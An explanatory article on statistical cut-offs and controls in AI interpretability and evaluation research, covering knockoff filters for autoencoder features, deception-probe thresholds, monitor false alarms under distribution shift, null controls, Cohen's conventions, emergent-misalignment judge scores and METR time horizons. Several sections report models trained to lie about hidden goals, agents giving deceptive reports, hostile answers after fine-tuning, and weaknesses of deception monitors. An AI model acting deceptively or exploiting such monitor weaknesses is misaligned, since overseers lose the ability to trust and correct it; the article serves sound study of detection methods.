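A target false discovery rate suits a search that produces a list of candidates, because a few mistakes in the list do little harm. The Bonferroni correction is more suitable when a single false pass would do serious harm, but its use in safety studies is disputed because it makes real dangers easier to miss.

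### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Sparse autoencoder features are often correlated, and one may seem relevant to a task only because it tends to be active alongside a relevant one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* handles this by comparing each feature with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that serves as a control.

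The study looks for features that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. It uses 4,096 labelled sentences and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M. The method must estimate how the features vary together, which requires more sentences than features, so the study keeps only the 512 features with the highest average activation.

Knockoffs need two properties. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the labels beyond what the original features carry. The study generates them with the formula

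X̃ = X(I − Σ<sup>−1</sup>S) + E

X is the table of activations, with one row per sentence, one column per feature, and each column's average subtracted. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, and I is the identity matrix. S equals sI, where the number s sets how much each knockoff differs from its original. E is random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ<sup>−1</sup>S, which gives the knockoffs the same covariance as the originals. The labels do not appear in the formula, so the second property holds. The number s cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If some features are nearly redundant, this limit is close to zero, so the knockoffs almost duplicate the originals and the method loses power.

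The study then fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. The statistic for feature j is the difference between the sizes of its coefficient and its knockoff's coefficient:

W<sub>j</sub> = |β<sub>j</sub>| − |β̃<sub>j</sub>|

An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant features have W at or above t. The cut-off is the smallest t for which

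(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q at 0.10, the cut-off was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features (25 percent) passed. At most 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (11 + 1)/129 is just under 0.10 and (12 + 1)/129 is just over it.

The 10 percent limit applies to the average over repeated studies, and it is guaranteed only if the knockoffs reproduce the full joint distribution of the features. The formula produces such knockoffs only for normally distributed data, but many sparse autoencoder activations are exactly zero. The study's knockoffs therefore match the features' averages and covariances but not the shape of their distribution. A null control with shuffled labels would help show how much this mismatch matters.

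The study also concludes that the other 75 percent of the features carry no signal about sentiment. The method doesn't support this, because it limits false positives, not false negatives. "Irrelevant" here also means only that a feature adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the other 511. As further evidence, the study reports that the average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rejected ones. But sorting features by W would produce such a gap even in pure noise.

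### Alarm levels for deception probes

A deception probe gives each answer a score, and its users must choose which scores raise an alarm. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained such a probe on activations from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They chose the cut-off that gave a 1 percent false-positive rate on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers.

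In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe judges an answer by its average score over all tokens, but the code had set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. When they set it using the average scores of whole answers instead, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The original cut-off must therefore have been lower than the corrected one, and it would have flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary answers.

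A false-positive rate refers to some unit, such as a token, an answer or a whole task. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5 percent rate per check will raise at least one false alarm in 40 percent of harmless tasks if it makes ten independent checks per task (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). False alarms can also accumulate when each run gets only one score. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to look for deceptive reports by AI agents. It gives each run the highest score of any token the agent wrote, so a longer run has more chances to set off a false alarm.

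Cooney and colleagues also tested the Apollo method on models they had trained to conceal something, again with the cut-off set on Alpaca. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies and 0.50 for guessing. AUROC, the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, was still 0.75. The scores therefore contained some information about lying, but the cut-off from ordinary text was in the wrong place to use it.

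In other cases, no cut-off would help. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard probe to a smaller model and found an AUROC of 0.374 on a test of lying about known facts, which means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The paper also cites earlier findings that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Newer probes can do much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on two models that denied having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them had. The best probe caught 94 percent of that model's lies and flagged 3 percent of the other model's honest denials.

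### What happens on different text?

A cut-off reliably gives the target rate only if later inputs resemble those used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set cut-offs to give 5 percent false positives on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then measured the rate on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, the rate rose to between 11.6 and 27.2 percent, depending on the language model. Calibrating on 200 prompts could by chance produce a rate of up to about 9 percent, so chance alone does not explain the rise. The table gives their results for a simple linear probe.

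| Language model | False alarms on ToxicChat, cut-off from Dolly | Attacks detected, cut-off from Dolly | Attacks detected, cut-off from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Resetting the cut-off on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to roughly the target, but the probe then missed many more attacks. Much of its apparent ability to detect attacks had come from a cut-off that flagged too many harmless prompts in real use. With MTK on Llama-2, the detection rate for one type of attack increased from 11 to 100 percent as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

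A false-positive rate can exceed its target even with a formal guarantee, because the guarantee assumes that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a filter for unwanted email, guarantees a rate of at most 1 percent under that assumption. When one version was calibrated on legitimate emails from Enron and tested on legitimate emails from another collection, the rate was 2.1 percent. Gao's activation monitors for agents had false-alarm rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent on test cases, against a target of 10 percent.

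### Requiring a small p-value and a minimum effect

A target rate of false positives controls errors only under the null hypothesis that the researchers modelled, which is usually that the effect is exactly zero. An effect too small to matter can still pass, so researchers often require a minimum observed effect as well as a p-value below 0.05.

William Goodman, Susan Spruill and Eugene Komaroff proposed this combined rule in 2019. Dreher, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion*, reproduced their simulation with 100,000 simulated studies. Each study tests whether a population's average differs from 100. The true average ranges from 75 to 125, the sample size from 5 to 100, and the smallest difference that would matter from 2 to 20. A false positive here means declaring an effect when the true difference is too small to matter, and a false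 negative means missing a difference that is large enough to matter.

| Rule for declaring an effect | False positives | False negatives | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 41.4% | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| p below 0.005 | 27.0% | 36.7% | 26.0% |
| Observed effect reaches the minimum | 19.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| p below 0.05 and observed effect reaches the minimum | 11.6% | 25.0% | 11.3% |
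| Whole 95% interval beyond the minimum | 0.6% | 52.5% | 1.0% |
| Test against all unimportant effects | 4.9% | 34.2% | 5.8% |

The ordinary test has an alpha of 5 percent but gave false positives in 41.4 percent of the studies with unimportant differences. Most of those differences were small but not zero, and the test is meant to detect any difference from zero. Lowering alpha to 0.5 percent helped less than adding a minimum effect and produced more false negatives.

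The combined rule had far fewer false positives than the ordinary test and only slightly more false negatives, but researchers cannot set its false-positive rate in advance. The result depends on the p-value when power is low, but only on the minimum effect size when power is high, because almost any observed effect above the minimum then has a small p-value too. After adjusting for how often important effects occurred, Dreher and colleagues found that the share of false findings was 14.2 percent at low power, 17.3 percent at medium power and 9.1 percent at high power. To keep false findings rare, they recommend using the rule only in high-power studies.

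The last rule in the table, which was not in the original comparison, does let researchers choose the rate of false positives. Its null hypothesis covers the whole range of unimportant effects, but researchers have to assume how common each effect in that range is. The rate was close to 5 percent because this assumption matched the simulation. When small effects were more common than assumed, the rate fell to 3.8 percent. It would exceed 5 percent if researchers wrongly assumed that most unimportant effects were close to zero.

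The rule that uses only the minimum effect made the correct decision most often, in 85.3 percent of the simulated studies, compared with 81.1 percent for the combined rule. But 55 percent of those studies had an important effect, which is probably far more than in a search through thousands of features. If only 10 percent had one and the error rates stayed the same, the minimum-effect rule would be right 82 percent of the time and the combined rule 87 percent. A rule that requires the whole interval to lie beyond the minimum would be right 94 percent of the time, but it would miss more than half of the important effects.

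## What should a finding about a model's internals have to beat?

Interpretability researchers often judge a result by how much it differs from a control, and the choice of control can affect the verdict more than the cut-off does. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) examined whether language models draw on a misleading hint when they explain the answer it suggested. In a preliminary experiment with 40 questions, copying activations from the model's answering stage into its explaining stage shifted its prediction of the explanation's first word by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself. Copying activations from a run with a different hint shifted the prediction almost as much, by 0.189.

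This result would pass any cut-off below 0.19 when compared with zero, but it differs from the other hint's result by only 0.005. Most of the shift came from a set-up mistake that copied activations to the wrong positions in the text. With the positions corrected, the difference between the hints was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

### Five controls, from weakest to strictest

The table lists five common controls, roughly in order of strictness.

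| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or guessing | Chance | Almost any edit would have some effect |
| A random direction | Any edit of this size would have the effect | The direction tracks something else in the text |
| A component matched on activity | Any equally active component would have the effect | The component has a related but different role |
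| The same method on a network with random weights | The input and the network's architecture produce the score without training | The trained network contains the information but does not use it |
| The same procedure fitted to shuffled labels | The procedure produces the effect whatever the labels | The labels coincide with some other property |

With enough data, even a tiny effect is easy to distinguish from zero. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models Eftekharizadeh studied, the 95 percent interval for an edit's effect excluded zero, even though the effect was only about 0.01 percent as large as that of changing the hint.

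Studies that edit a model's activations often use random directions as a control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that influences whether the model declines to answer. Pushing the activations along random directions had no clear systematic effect, so the size of the push cannot explain the result. But this control came from a single run, and it is easy to beat because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the tested direction and to most other meaningful directions.

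*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions as a baseline for a probe that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary conversations. The probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions averaged about 0.5 in all six models. That average is uninformative because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, and both versions are equally likely. The small variation around 0.5 is useful evidence, but a probe that had learned only the typical topics of test prompts would also beat random directions.

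On some measures, almost any fitted direction will beat random ones. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction accounted for 1.6 to 4.8 percent of the variation in activations, more than any of 500 random directions. A random direction accounts on average for one part in d, where d is the number of activation dimensions, so any direction along which the activations vary much more than average would probably have beaten all 500.

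Researchers can make random directions harder to beat by drawing them from the dimensions in which the network's activations vary most. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing edits to activations, draws some from the top eight. Similarly, researchers can compare a sparse autoencoder feature with others that are active about as often and as strongly, because removing a highly active feature tends to change the output whatever the feature represents.

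A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds something in it must be picking up the input, the architecture or the researchers' expectations. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) had the language model Claude read networks' weights and name the task each network had learned. The researchers included untrained networks and always allowed "untrained / random weights" as an answer. If Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, it could only be relying on prior expectations. Another control reordered the networks' units without changing what the networks computed, but this was nearly trivial for Claude, so passing it was weak evidence.

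The order of the controls in the table depends on the method. For edits to activations, shuffled labels are usually the hardest control to beat, because the same procedure is still used to get a direction from real activations. For probes, a network with random weights is much harder to beat than shuffled labels, because a probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than guessing on new data.

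### Probes on untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper proposes a test to prevent similar mistakes in interpretability. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculate

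p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The paper uses 100 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

Its first experiment trained a probe on each layer of BERT, an early language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in the random networks. A probe can do well even on a random network because the network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and the probe can learn which patterns belong to words such as "excellent" and "awful". The later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random networks, so a larger experiment might have separated them.

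The second experiment used probes to identify parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the representations of individual words and remains after passing through random layers. The test measures what training adds to that information.

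In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, which are the input to the first layer, and randomised only the later computation. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning they accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

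That figure shows that the lead is very unlikely to be chance, but it exaggerates its size because the random networks differed little from one another. The choice of what to randomise also matters. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, the trained network's lead would have included the geographical information in the embeddings, making the later layers appear to contribute more than they did.

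### A direction that beat a random one

Eftekharizadeh's main experiment compared a fitted direction with a random direction and one fitted to shuffled labels. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was correct. This hint raised the share of questions on which Llama-3.2-3B chose that answer by 64 percentage points, yet only 0.4 percent of its explanations mentioned the expert. The experiment tested whether the hint still influenced the explanation internally.

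For each question i, the method records the model's activations h under a hint for X and under a hint for another wrong option, X′. It treats the activations as the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part β that depends on the option named in the hint. Subtracting removes the question's part:

d<sub>i</sub> = h<sub>i</sub>(X′) − h<sub>i</sub>(X) = β<sub>X′</sub> − β<sub>X</sub> + noise

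A least-squares fit estimates β for each option. The direction for a pair of options is the difference between their estimates, scaled to length one. On questions left out of the fit, the estimates accounted for 95 percent of the variation in d, so the activations contained the hint.

The experiment then removed the component of the activations along this direction and measured the model's prediction of the explanation's first word. The prediction moved by 0.0028 (interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), or 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the hint. Random directions drawn to match the typical variation of the activations moved it slightly the other way, by 0.0003 to 0.0010. Directions fitted to randomly reassigned option labels moved it the same way as the real direction, by 0.0017 to 0.0022, reproducing 61 to 76 percent of the real direction's effect.

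The study's rule required the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95 percent interval for that share. Eftekharizadeh considers half too much for an effect that supposedly depends on the hint. The table compares this rule with a simpler one across the three random seeds used to generate the controls.

| Rule | Passes against a random direction | Passes against shuffled labels |
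|---|---|---|
| Effect reliably larger than the control's | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Control reproduces less than half the effect | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Under the paper's own rule, the finding failed against a random direction in two of three seeds. That rule compares absolute sizes, so a control effect in the opposite direction also counts against the finding. The paper's statement that a random direction alone would not have rejected the finding is true under the simpler rule. By the count of failed seeds, the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of control, but the control mattered more for the interpretation. The effect looks specific to the hint when compared with random directions, but the shuffled labels show that most of it can arise without the correct labels.

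A comparison with a control is also misleading if the two edits differ in size. Scaling every direction to length one does not prevent this, because the size of an edit depends on how large the activations' component along the removed direction is. The median edit with shuffled labels was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real one, so edit size probably does not explain that result. Edits with random directions were about 1.9 times as large as the real one.

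This problem affects the study's only passing result, which was in Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the component along the direction with its value under the other hint had an effect of 0.00047. The shuffled-label control reproduced only 16 to 23 percent of this effect, and the random direction reproduced 1 to 4 percent. But the real edit was about three times as large as the shuffled-label edit and twelve times as large as the random one. If effects grew in proportion to the edits, a shuffled-label edit of equal size would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65 percent of the effect, and the finding might well have failed.

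### Accepting a feature and confirming its role

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* defines three rates for judging an acceptance test:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of null controls that the test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine cases that the test accepts.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the null controls, that an independent test of the claim's consequences also supports.

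The paper's physics experiments illustrate the first two. The researchers built 24 artificial systems with known correct simplifications and tested 72 null controls. A rule that required a simplified description to predict its own future accepted 47 of the nulls (65 percent). When the rule also required the description to preserve certain measurements of the original system, it accepted none of the nulls and still accepted all 24 correct simplifications.

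A null control can also show that a score does not test the claim at all. In one study, researchers fitted mappings between the activations of different language models and calculated CKA, a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Randomly rotating a mapping destroyed the correspondence, but CKA stayed at 0.61 because it depends only on the activations, not on the mapping. No cut-off for CKA could therefore distinguish the correct mapping from the rotated one.

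The sparse autoencoder experiment had the opposite problem. Its fourfold rule for token frequency, or enrichment, accepted none of its 16 null features, but these were easy to reject. They included random directions, scrambled or noisy copies of real features, and features that were almost never active. None scored above 1.2, while the real features used to make the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. The paper says that these nulls "tests little". Even if the 16 had been independent draws from a wider population of empty features, rejecting all of them would rule out only an acceptance rate above about 17 percent.

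To measure consequence agreement, the researchers removed each feature's contribution and compared the damage to predictions of its token, ΔL<sub>C</sub>, with the damage to other predictions, ΔL<sub>other</sub>. They counted a feature as supported if ΔL<sub>C</sub> was positive and

(ΔL<sub>C</sub> − ΔL<sub>other</sub>) / standard error > 1.96

This test supported 45 percent of the 405 accepted features, compared with 0.5 percent of the controls matched on activity. The rate for accepted features ranged from 24 to 58 percent across the four model layers.

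The 0.5 percent figure makes the contrast look slightly greater than it is. Each accepted feature had to pass once, but the researchers combined the results of its three controls by majority. With only one control per feature, the rate is 2 percent, close to the 2.5 percent expected by chance with a one-sided cut-off of 1.96. That still leaves a large gap of 43 points, so high enrichment clearly carries information about a feature's role.

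A stricter enrichment cut-off would not have solved the problem. The ablation test supported 55 percent of the ten most enriched features in each layer, compared with 45 percent of the top 150. The researchers also left out 191 features whose tokens were too rare in the test text. Counting these as unsupported would lower the overall rate to 31 percent.

### A required gap of ten points

Some studies set a cut-off for the difference between a result and its control. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) studied whether sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find features with the same function. Li matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another, removed each of the two separately from an image-processing network, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between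 the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature, which is a squared relative error of at most 0.25.

Li decided in advance that the share of matched pairs that passed had to exceed the share q in a control by more than

m(q) = min{0.1, (1 − q)/2}

The required gap is ten points if up to 80 percent of control pairs pass. Above 80 percent, the required gap shrinks because there is less room for improvement. At 90 percent, it would be five points.

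The main control matched features to an autoencoder whose directions stayed random throughout training. The table shows the results for 2,560 matched pairs and 3,200 control pairs in each setting.

| Network and layer | Matched pairs that passed | 95% interval | Control pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 11.9% | 9.6–14.2% | 0% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41.3% | 37.7–45.1% | 0% |
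| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 69.9% | 66.8–73.1% | 0% |

All three settings met the requirement, but DINOv2 layer 6 did so by only 1.9 points. Because no control pair passed, the rule in effect required more than 10 percent of matched pairs to pass. The interval for layer 6 extends below 10 percent, so layer 6 would have failed if the whole interval had to be above 10 percent. It would also have failed if the maximum error allowed for a pair had been 0.1 instead of 0.25, since only 7.5 percent of pairs passed at that stricter limit.

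The result was fairly stable. On new images, 12.3 percent of the same pairs passed, and with a new sample of features, 11.6 percent of pairs passed. It remains uncertain whether a ten-point gap is the right standard. Finding 304 passes against none is strong evidence that some features recur, but a failure rate of 88 percent is far too high for a researcher who plans to reuse a feature from another autoencoder without checking it.

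A second requirement in Li's study was a minimum gap between how often the test gave the same result on two halves of the images and how often a rule that needed less computation predicted that result. In layer 6 the gap was 0.0117 and the minimum was 0.0113, so it met the requirement by one pair in 2,560. On new images the gap fell short in every setting.

In layer 6, the control with random directions also had about twice as many active features as the trained autoencoders and reconstructed the activations less accurately. Li later added a control that kept the trained autoencoders and shuffled only the matches, and none of its 4,608 pairs passed. So mismatched features also fail when both autoencoders are fully trained, but this does not show how much the differences in training contributed to the failures in the main control. The shuffled control is also easy to beat, because removing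 two unrelated features will rarely change the output in nearly the same way. Pairing each feature with its second-closest counterpart would be a harder test of the matching.

### Can a control be too strict?

A common objection to strict controls is that they can reject true findings. This can happen when the control contains some of the effect under test. *SteerCheck* finds a direction by averaging the differences d<sub>i</sub> between paired activations, such as those from an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. Its strictest control gives each difference a random sign ε<sub>i</sub>, either plus or minus one, before averaging:

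v = (ε<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + … + ε<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>) / n

The random signs are meant to cancel whatever the differences have in common, but they rarely balance exactly, so a little of the common part remains. With more pairs, this remainder shrinks at the same rate as the noise around it. If researchers then scale the control to the same length as the real direction, the two still overlap however many pairs there are. For example, if the common part is as large as the typical variation between pairs, the median cosine between the control and the real direction is about 0.56, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. An edit along such a control may reproduce part of a genuine effect. *SteerCheck* notes that overlap alone does not invalidate the comparison, but it does limit what the control can distinguish.

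Eftekharizadeh's shuffled-label control has a similar weakness. Its directions are weighted sums of the same differences d<sub>i</sub>, and the choice of option accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in those differences. Because there are at most seven options, most of each shuffled direction must lie within the six or fewer dimensions that distinguish them. Removing a shuffled direction therefore probably removes some real information about the hint. The control reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, which is good evidence that the effect was not specific to one pair of options, but some of that overlap may come from the hint rather than the fitting procedure. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the model's use of the hint is "not established", and a failure against this control cannot support a stronger conclusion.

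Positive controls can measure how often a strict test rejects true findings. Researchers run the full comparison on these controls and calculate the share that pass, the positive acceptance rate. Without this step, a test that rejects everything would look perfect because its null acceptance rate would be zero.

One of the physics tests in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows how a strict cut-off can reject real effects. The test infers that a process has an undetected product when the measured outputs fall short of the inputs. It ignores any shortfall below 6 percent so that small calibration errors don't trigger it. As a result, it rejected real missing products of 2.5 and 5 percent, although the shortfalls were 16 and 31 standard errors from zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on how small a missing product the user needs to find.

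As a positive control for the autoencoder features, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations would most affect the prediction of each token, then checked whether the ablation test detected its removal. The test detected 79 and 100 percent of these directions in the two layers of Pythia-160M, but 55 and 7 percent in the two layers of Pythia-410M. In the larger model, removing the direction often damaged other predictions more than the intended one (for 93 percent of directions in one layer). The positive control therefore failed in that model, and the low detection rates are weak evidence of how well the test works.

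In the layers where the positive control worked, the test detected 90 percent of the known directions overall. It supported 40 percent of the accepted features, and none of the matched controls passed. If the test detected real features as well as it detected the known directions, the share of accepted features with a specific role would be 0.40/0.90, or about 44 percent. The true share may be higher, because the known directions were chosen for their strong influence on a token, and the test would be more likely to miss a feature with a weaker role.

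A different test of the same features also suggests that ablation misses some of their roles. The researchers activated each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the associated token. It did for 65 percent of the 405 features, including 100 that the ablation test had not supported. Counting features supported by either test raises the share from 45 to 70 percent. However, the activation test had no matched controls, so some of the 100 additional features may have passed because of an effect that any equally active feature would have produced.

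## Where do round-number cut-offs and rules built from past failures come from?

Many published cut-offs come from convention or a past mistake rather than from a calculation or a control. They can still be useful, but some sources justify theirs much better than others.

### Cohen's small, medium and large effects

Jacob Cohen's benchmarks for the effect size d are probably the most widely copied round-number cut-offs. A d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cohen wanted to help psychologists run power analyses when they had little idea how large an effect to expect. In a 1962 review of psychology experiments he used 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and later adopted the present values in his handbook *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*. He meant 0.5 to be an effect a careful observer could see with the naked eye, and set the other two values at equal distances below and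 above it. He illustrated the three sizes with the difference in average height between girls aged 15 and 16 (0.2), 14 and 18 (0.5), and 13 and 18 (0.8).

Cohen warned that the labels are relative to the field and even to the methods of each study. He recommended his values only for researchers who had no better basis for an estimate.

The convention of 80 percent power also comes from Cohen. He suggested treating a false positive as about four times as serious as a false negative, so a study at a 5 percent significance level could accept a 20 percent risk of missing a real effect. He made that judgement for psychology, and safety evaluators may weigh the two errors differently.

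### When the spread comes from random seeds or fixed prompts

In Cohen's height example, the spread is the variation between people, which readers know from daily life. In AI experiments, the spread is often the variation between training runs that differ only in random seed, and it can be tiny.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained each version of a sparse autoencoder 13 times. One version reproduced 82.8 percent of the variation in a model's activations and another 84.6 percent. The standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.1 percentage points, so the 1.8-point gap gave a Cohen's d of 16.5, about 20 times his threshold for a large effect. A gap of 0.09 points would have counted as large. Switching on random sampling had a much bigger effect, lowering the figure from 90.0 to 32.9 percent, but Cohen's scale labels both changes "large". Baker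 and Li caution that d measures how cleanly two versions separate, not how much the difference matters.

They adopted a second convention, a significance of five standard deviations, which particle physicists traditionally require for a discovery. They calculated p-values by shuffling results between two versions. With n seeds per version, the lowest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n results out of 2n. This is low enough to reach five standard deviations only when n is at least 13, so the convention determined how many autoencoders they had to train.

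A fixed set of prompts can inflate d in the same way. Suppose two models answer the same 200 prompts and a grader marks each answer out of 100. The models average 62 and 60. The size of d depends on which spread the researchers divide by:

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation | d | Cohen's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks, from prompt to prompt | 25 | 0.08 | Below small |
| Gap between the models, from prompt to prompt | 15 | 0.13 | Below small |
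| Average mark, from one run of all 200 prompts to the next | 0.5 | 4 | Far above large |

Repeated runs reuse the same prompts, so they measure only how much the models' answers vary by chance. With 200 new prompts, the gap between the models would have a standard error of about 1.1 points (15/√200), so the 2-point lead could easily be due to the choice of prompts. A standardised effect size means little unless researchers also report the raw difference and say what the spread measures.

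### Judge scores of 30 and 50

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They had another language model, GPT-4o, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

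The coherence limit excludes nonsense, which a model can produce when training damages it and which is not evidence of hostile intent. But the limit can also change the reported rate, depending on whether researchers count incoherent answers in the total. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are incoherent and 120 are coherent and misaligned. The misaligned answers are 12 percent of all answers but 20 percent of the coherent ones.

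The limit of 30 is harder to interpret because the scale has no unit. A score of 30 reflects how one grading model applied one set of instructions, and another grader might give the same answer a 40. The limit also hides partial changes. If training lowers scores from 90 to 35, the answers are clearly worse but none counts as misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) instead compared the averages and standard deviations of the scores before and after training. This avoids the limit, but the results still depend on the grader.

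### Why METR uses 50 and 80 percent success

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a much fuller reason for its main number. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured how long skilled people took to complete software tasks and how often models succeeded at them. They then fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

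Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns zero into 50 percent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h, called the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR chose a 50 percent success level for its time horizons because it is the easiest to estimate reliably, as Ord (2025) explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* The curve is steepest there. With a β of 0.6 (roughly the average, according to METR's 2025 *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*), success near 50 percent falls by about 15 points for each doubling of task length. Near 99 percent it falls by only about 0.6 points, so even a small error in the success rate greatly changes the estimated horizon. METR's *Task-Completion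 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would have more influence. If a fault makes one task in 100 impossible, even a perfect model can complete only 99 percent of them.

Horizon estimates at high success levels also depend more on the assumed curve. Ord proposes a simpler curve, in which a model has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

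| Required success rate | Horizon on METR's curve, with a β of 0.6 | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 52 seconds |

METR also reports the 80 percent horizon, partly to check whether choosing 50 percent affects its conclusions. The choice made almost no difference to the rate of progress in the 2025 data, where the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213. But it made a big difference to the horizon of any one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. METR's reason therefore supports using 50 percent to track a trend, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model for a given job may need a much higher success rate.

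A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This variation in difficulty affects the 80 percent level more than the 50 percent level. Suppose a typical task of a given length has an 80 percent success rate, but half of the tasks of that length are easier and half are harder by the same amount in log odds, with success rates of 97 and 35 percent. The average is then only 66 percent. The same shift around 50 percent gives 88 and 12 percent, which still average 50. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues on these grounds that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. This argument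 alone doesn't seem to justify so large a correction, because METR fits its curves to easy and hard tasks together, which should already capture much of the effect.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, objects that METR judges models against fixed success rates even though it also measured how often people succeeded. According to Ord, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so by METR's standard people would have a 50 percent horizon of about an hour and a half. That figure probably understates what people can do, because METR encouraged them to abandon tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. Still, a model that succeeds half the time on such tasks may be doing as well as the people in the study.

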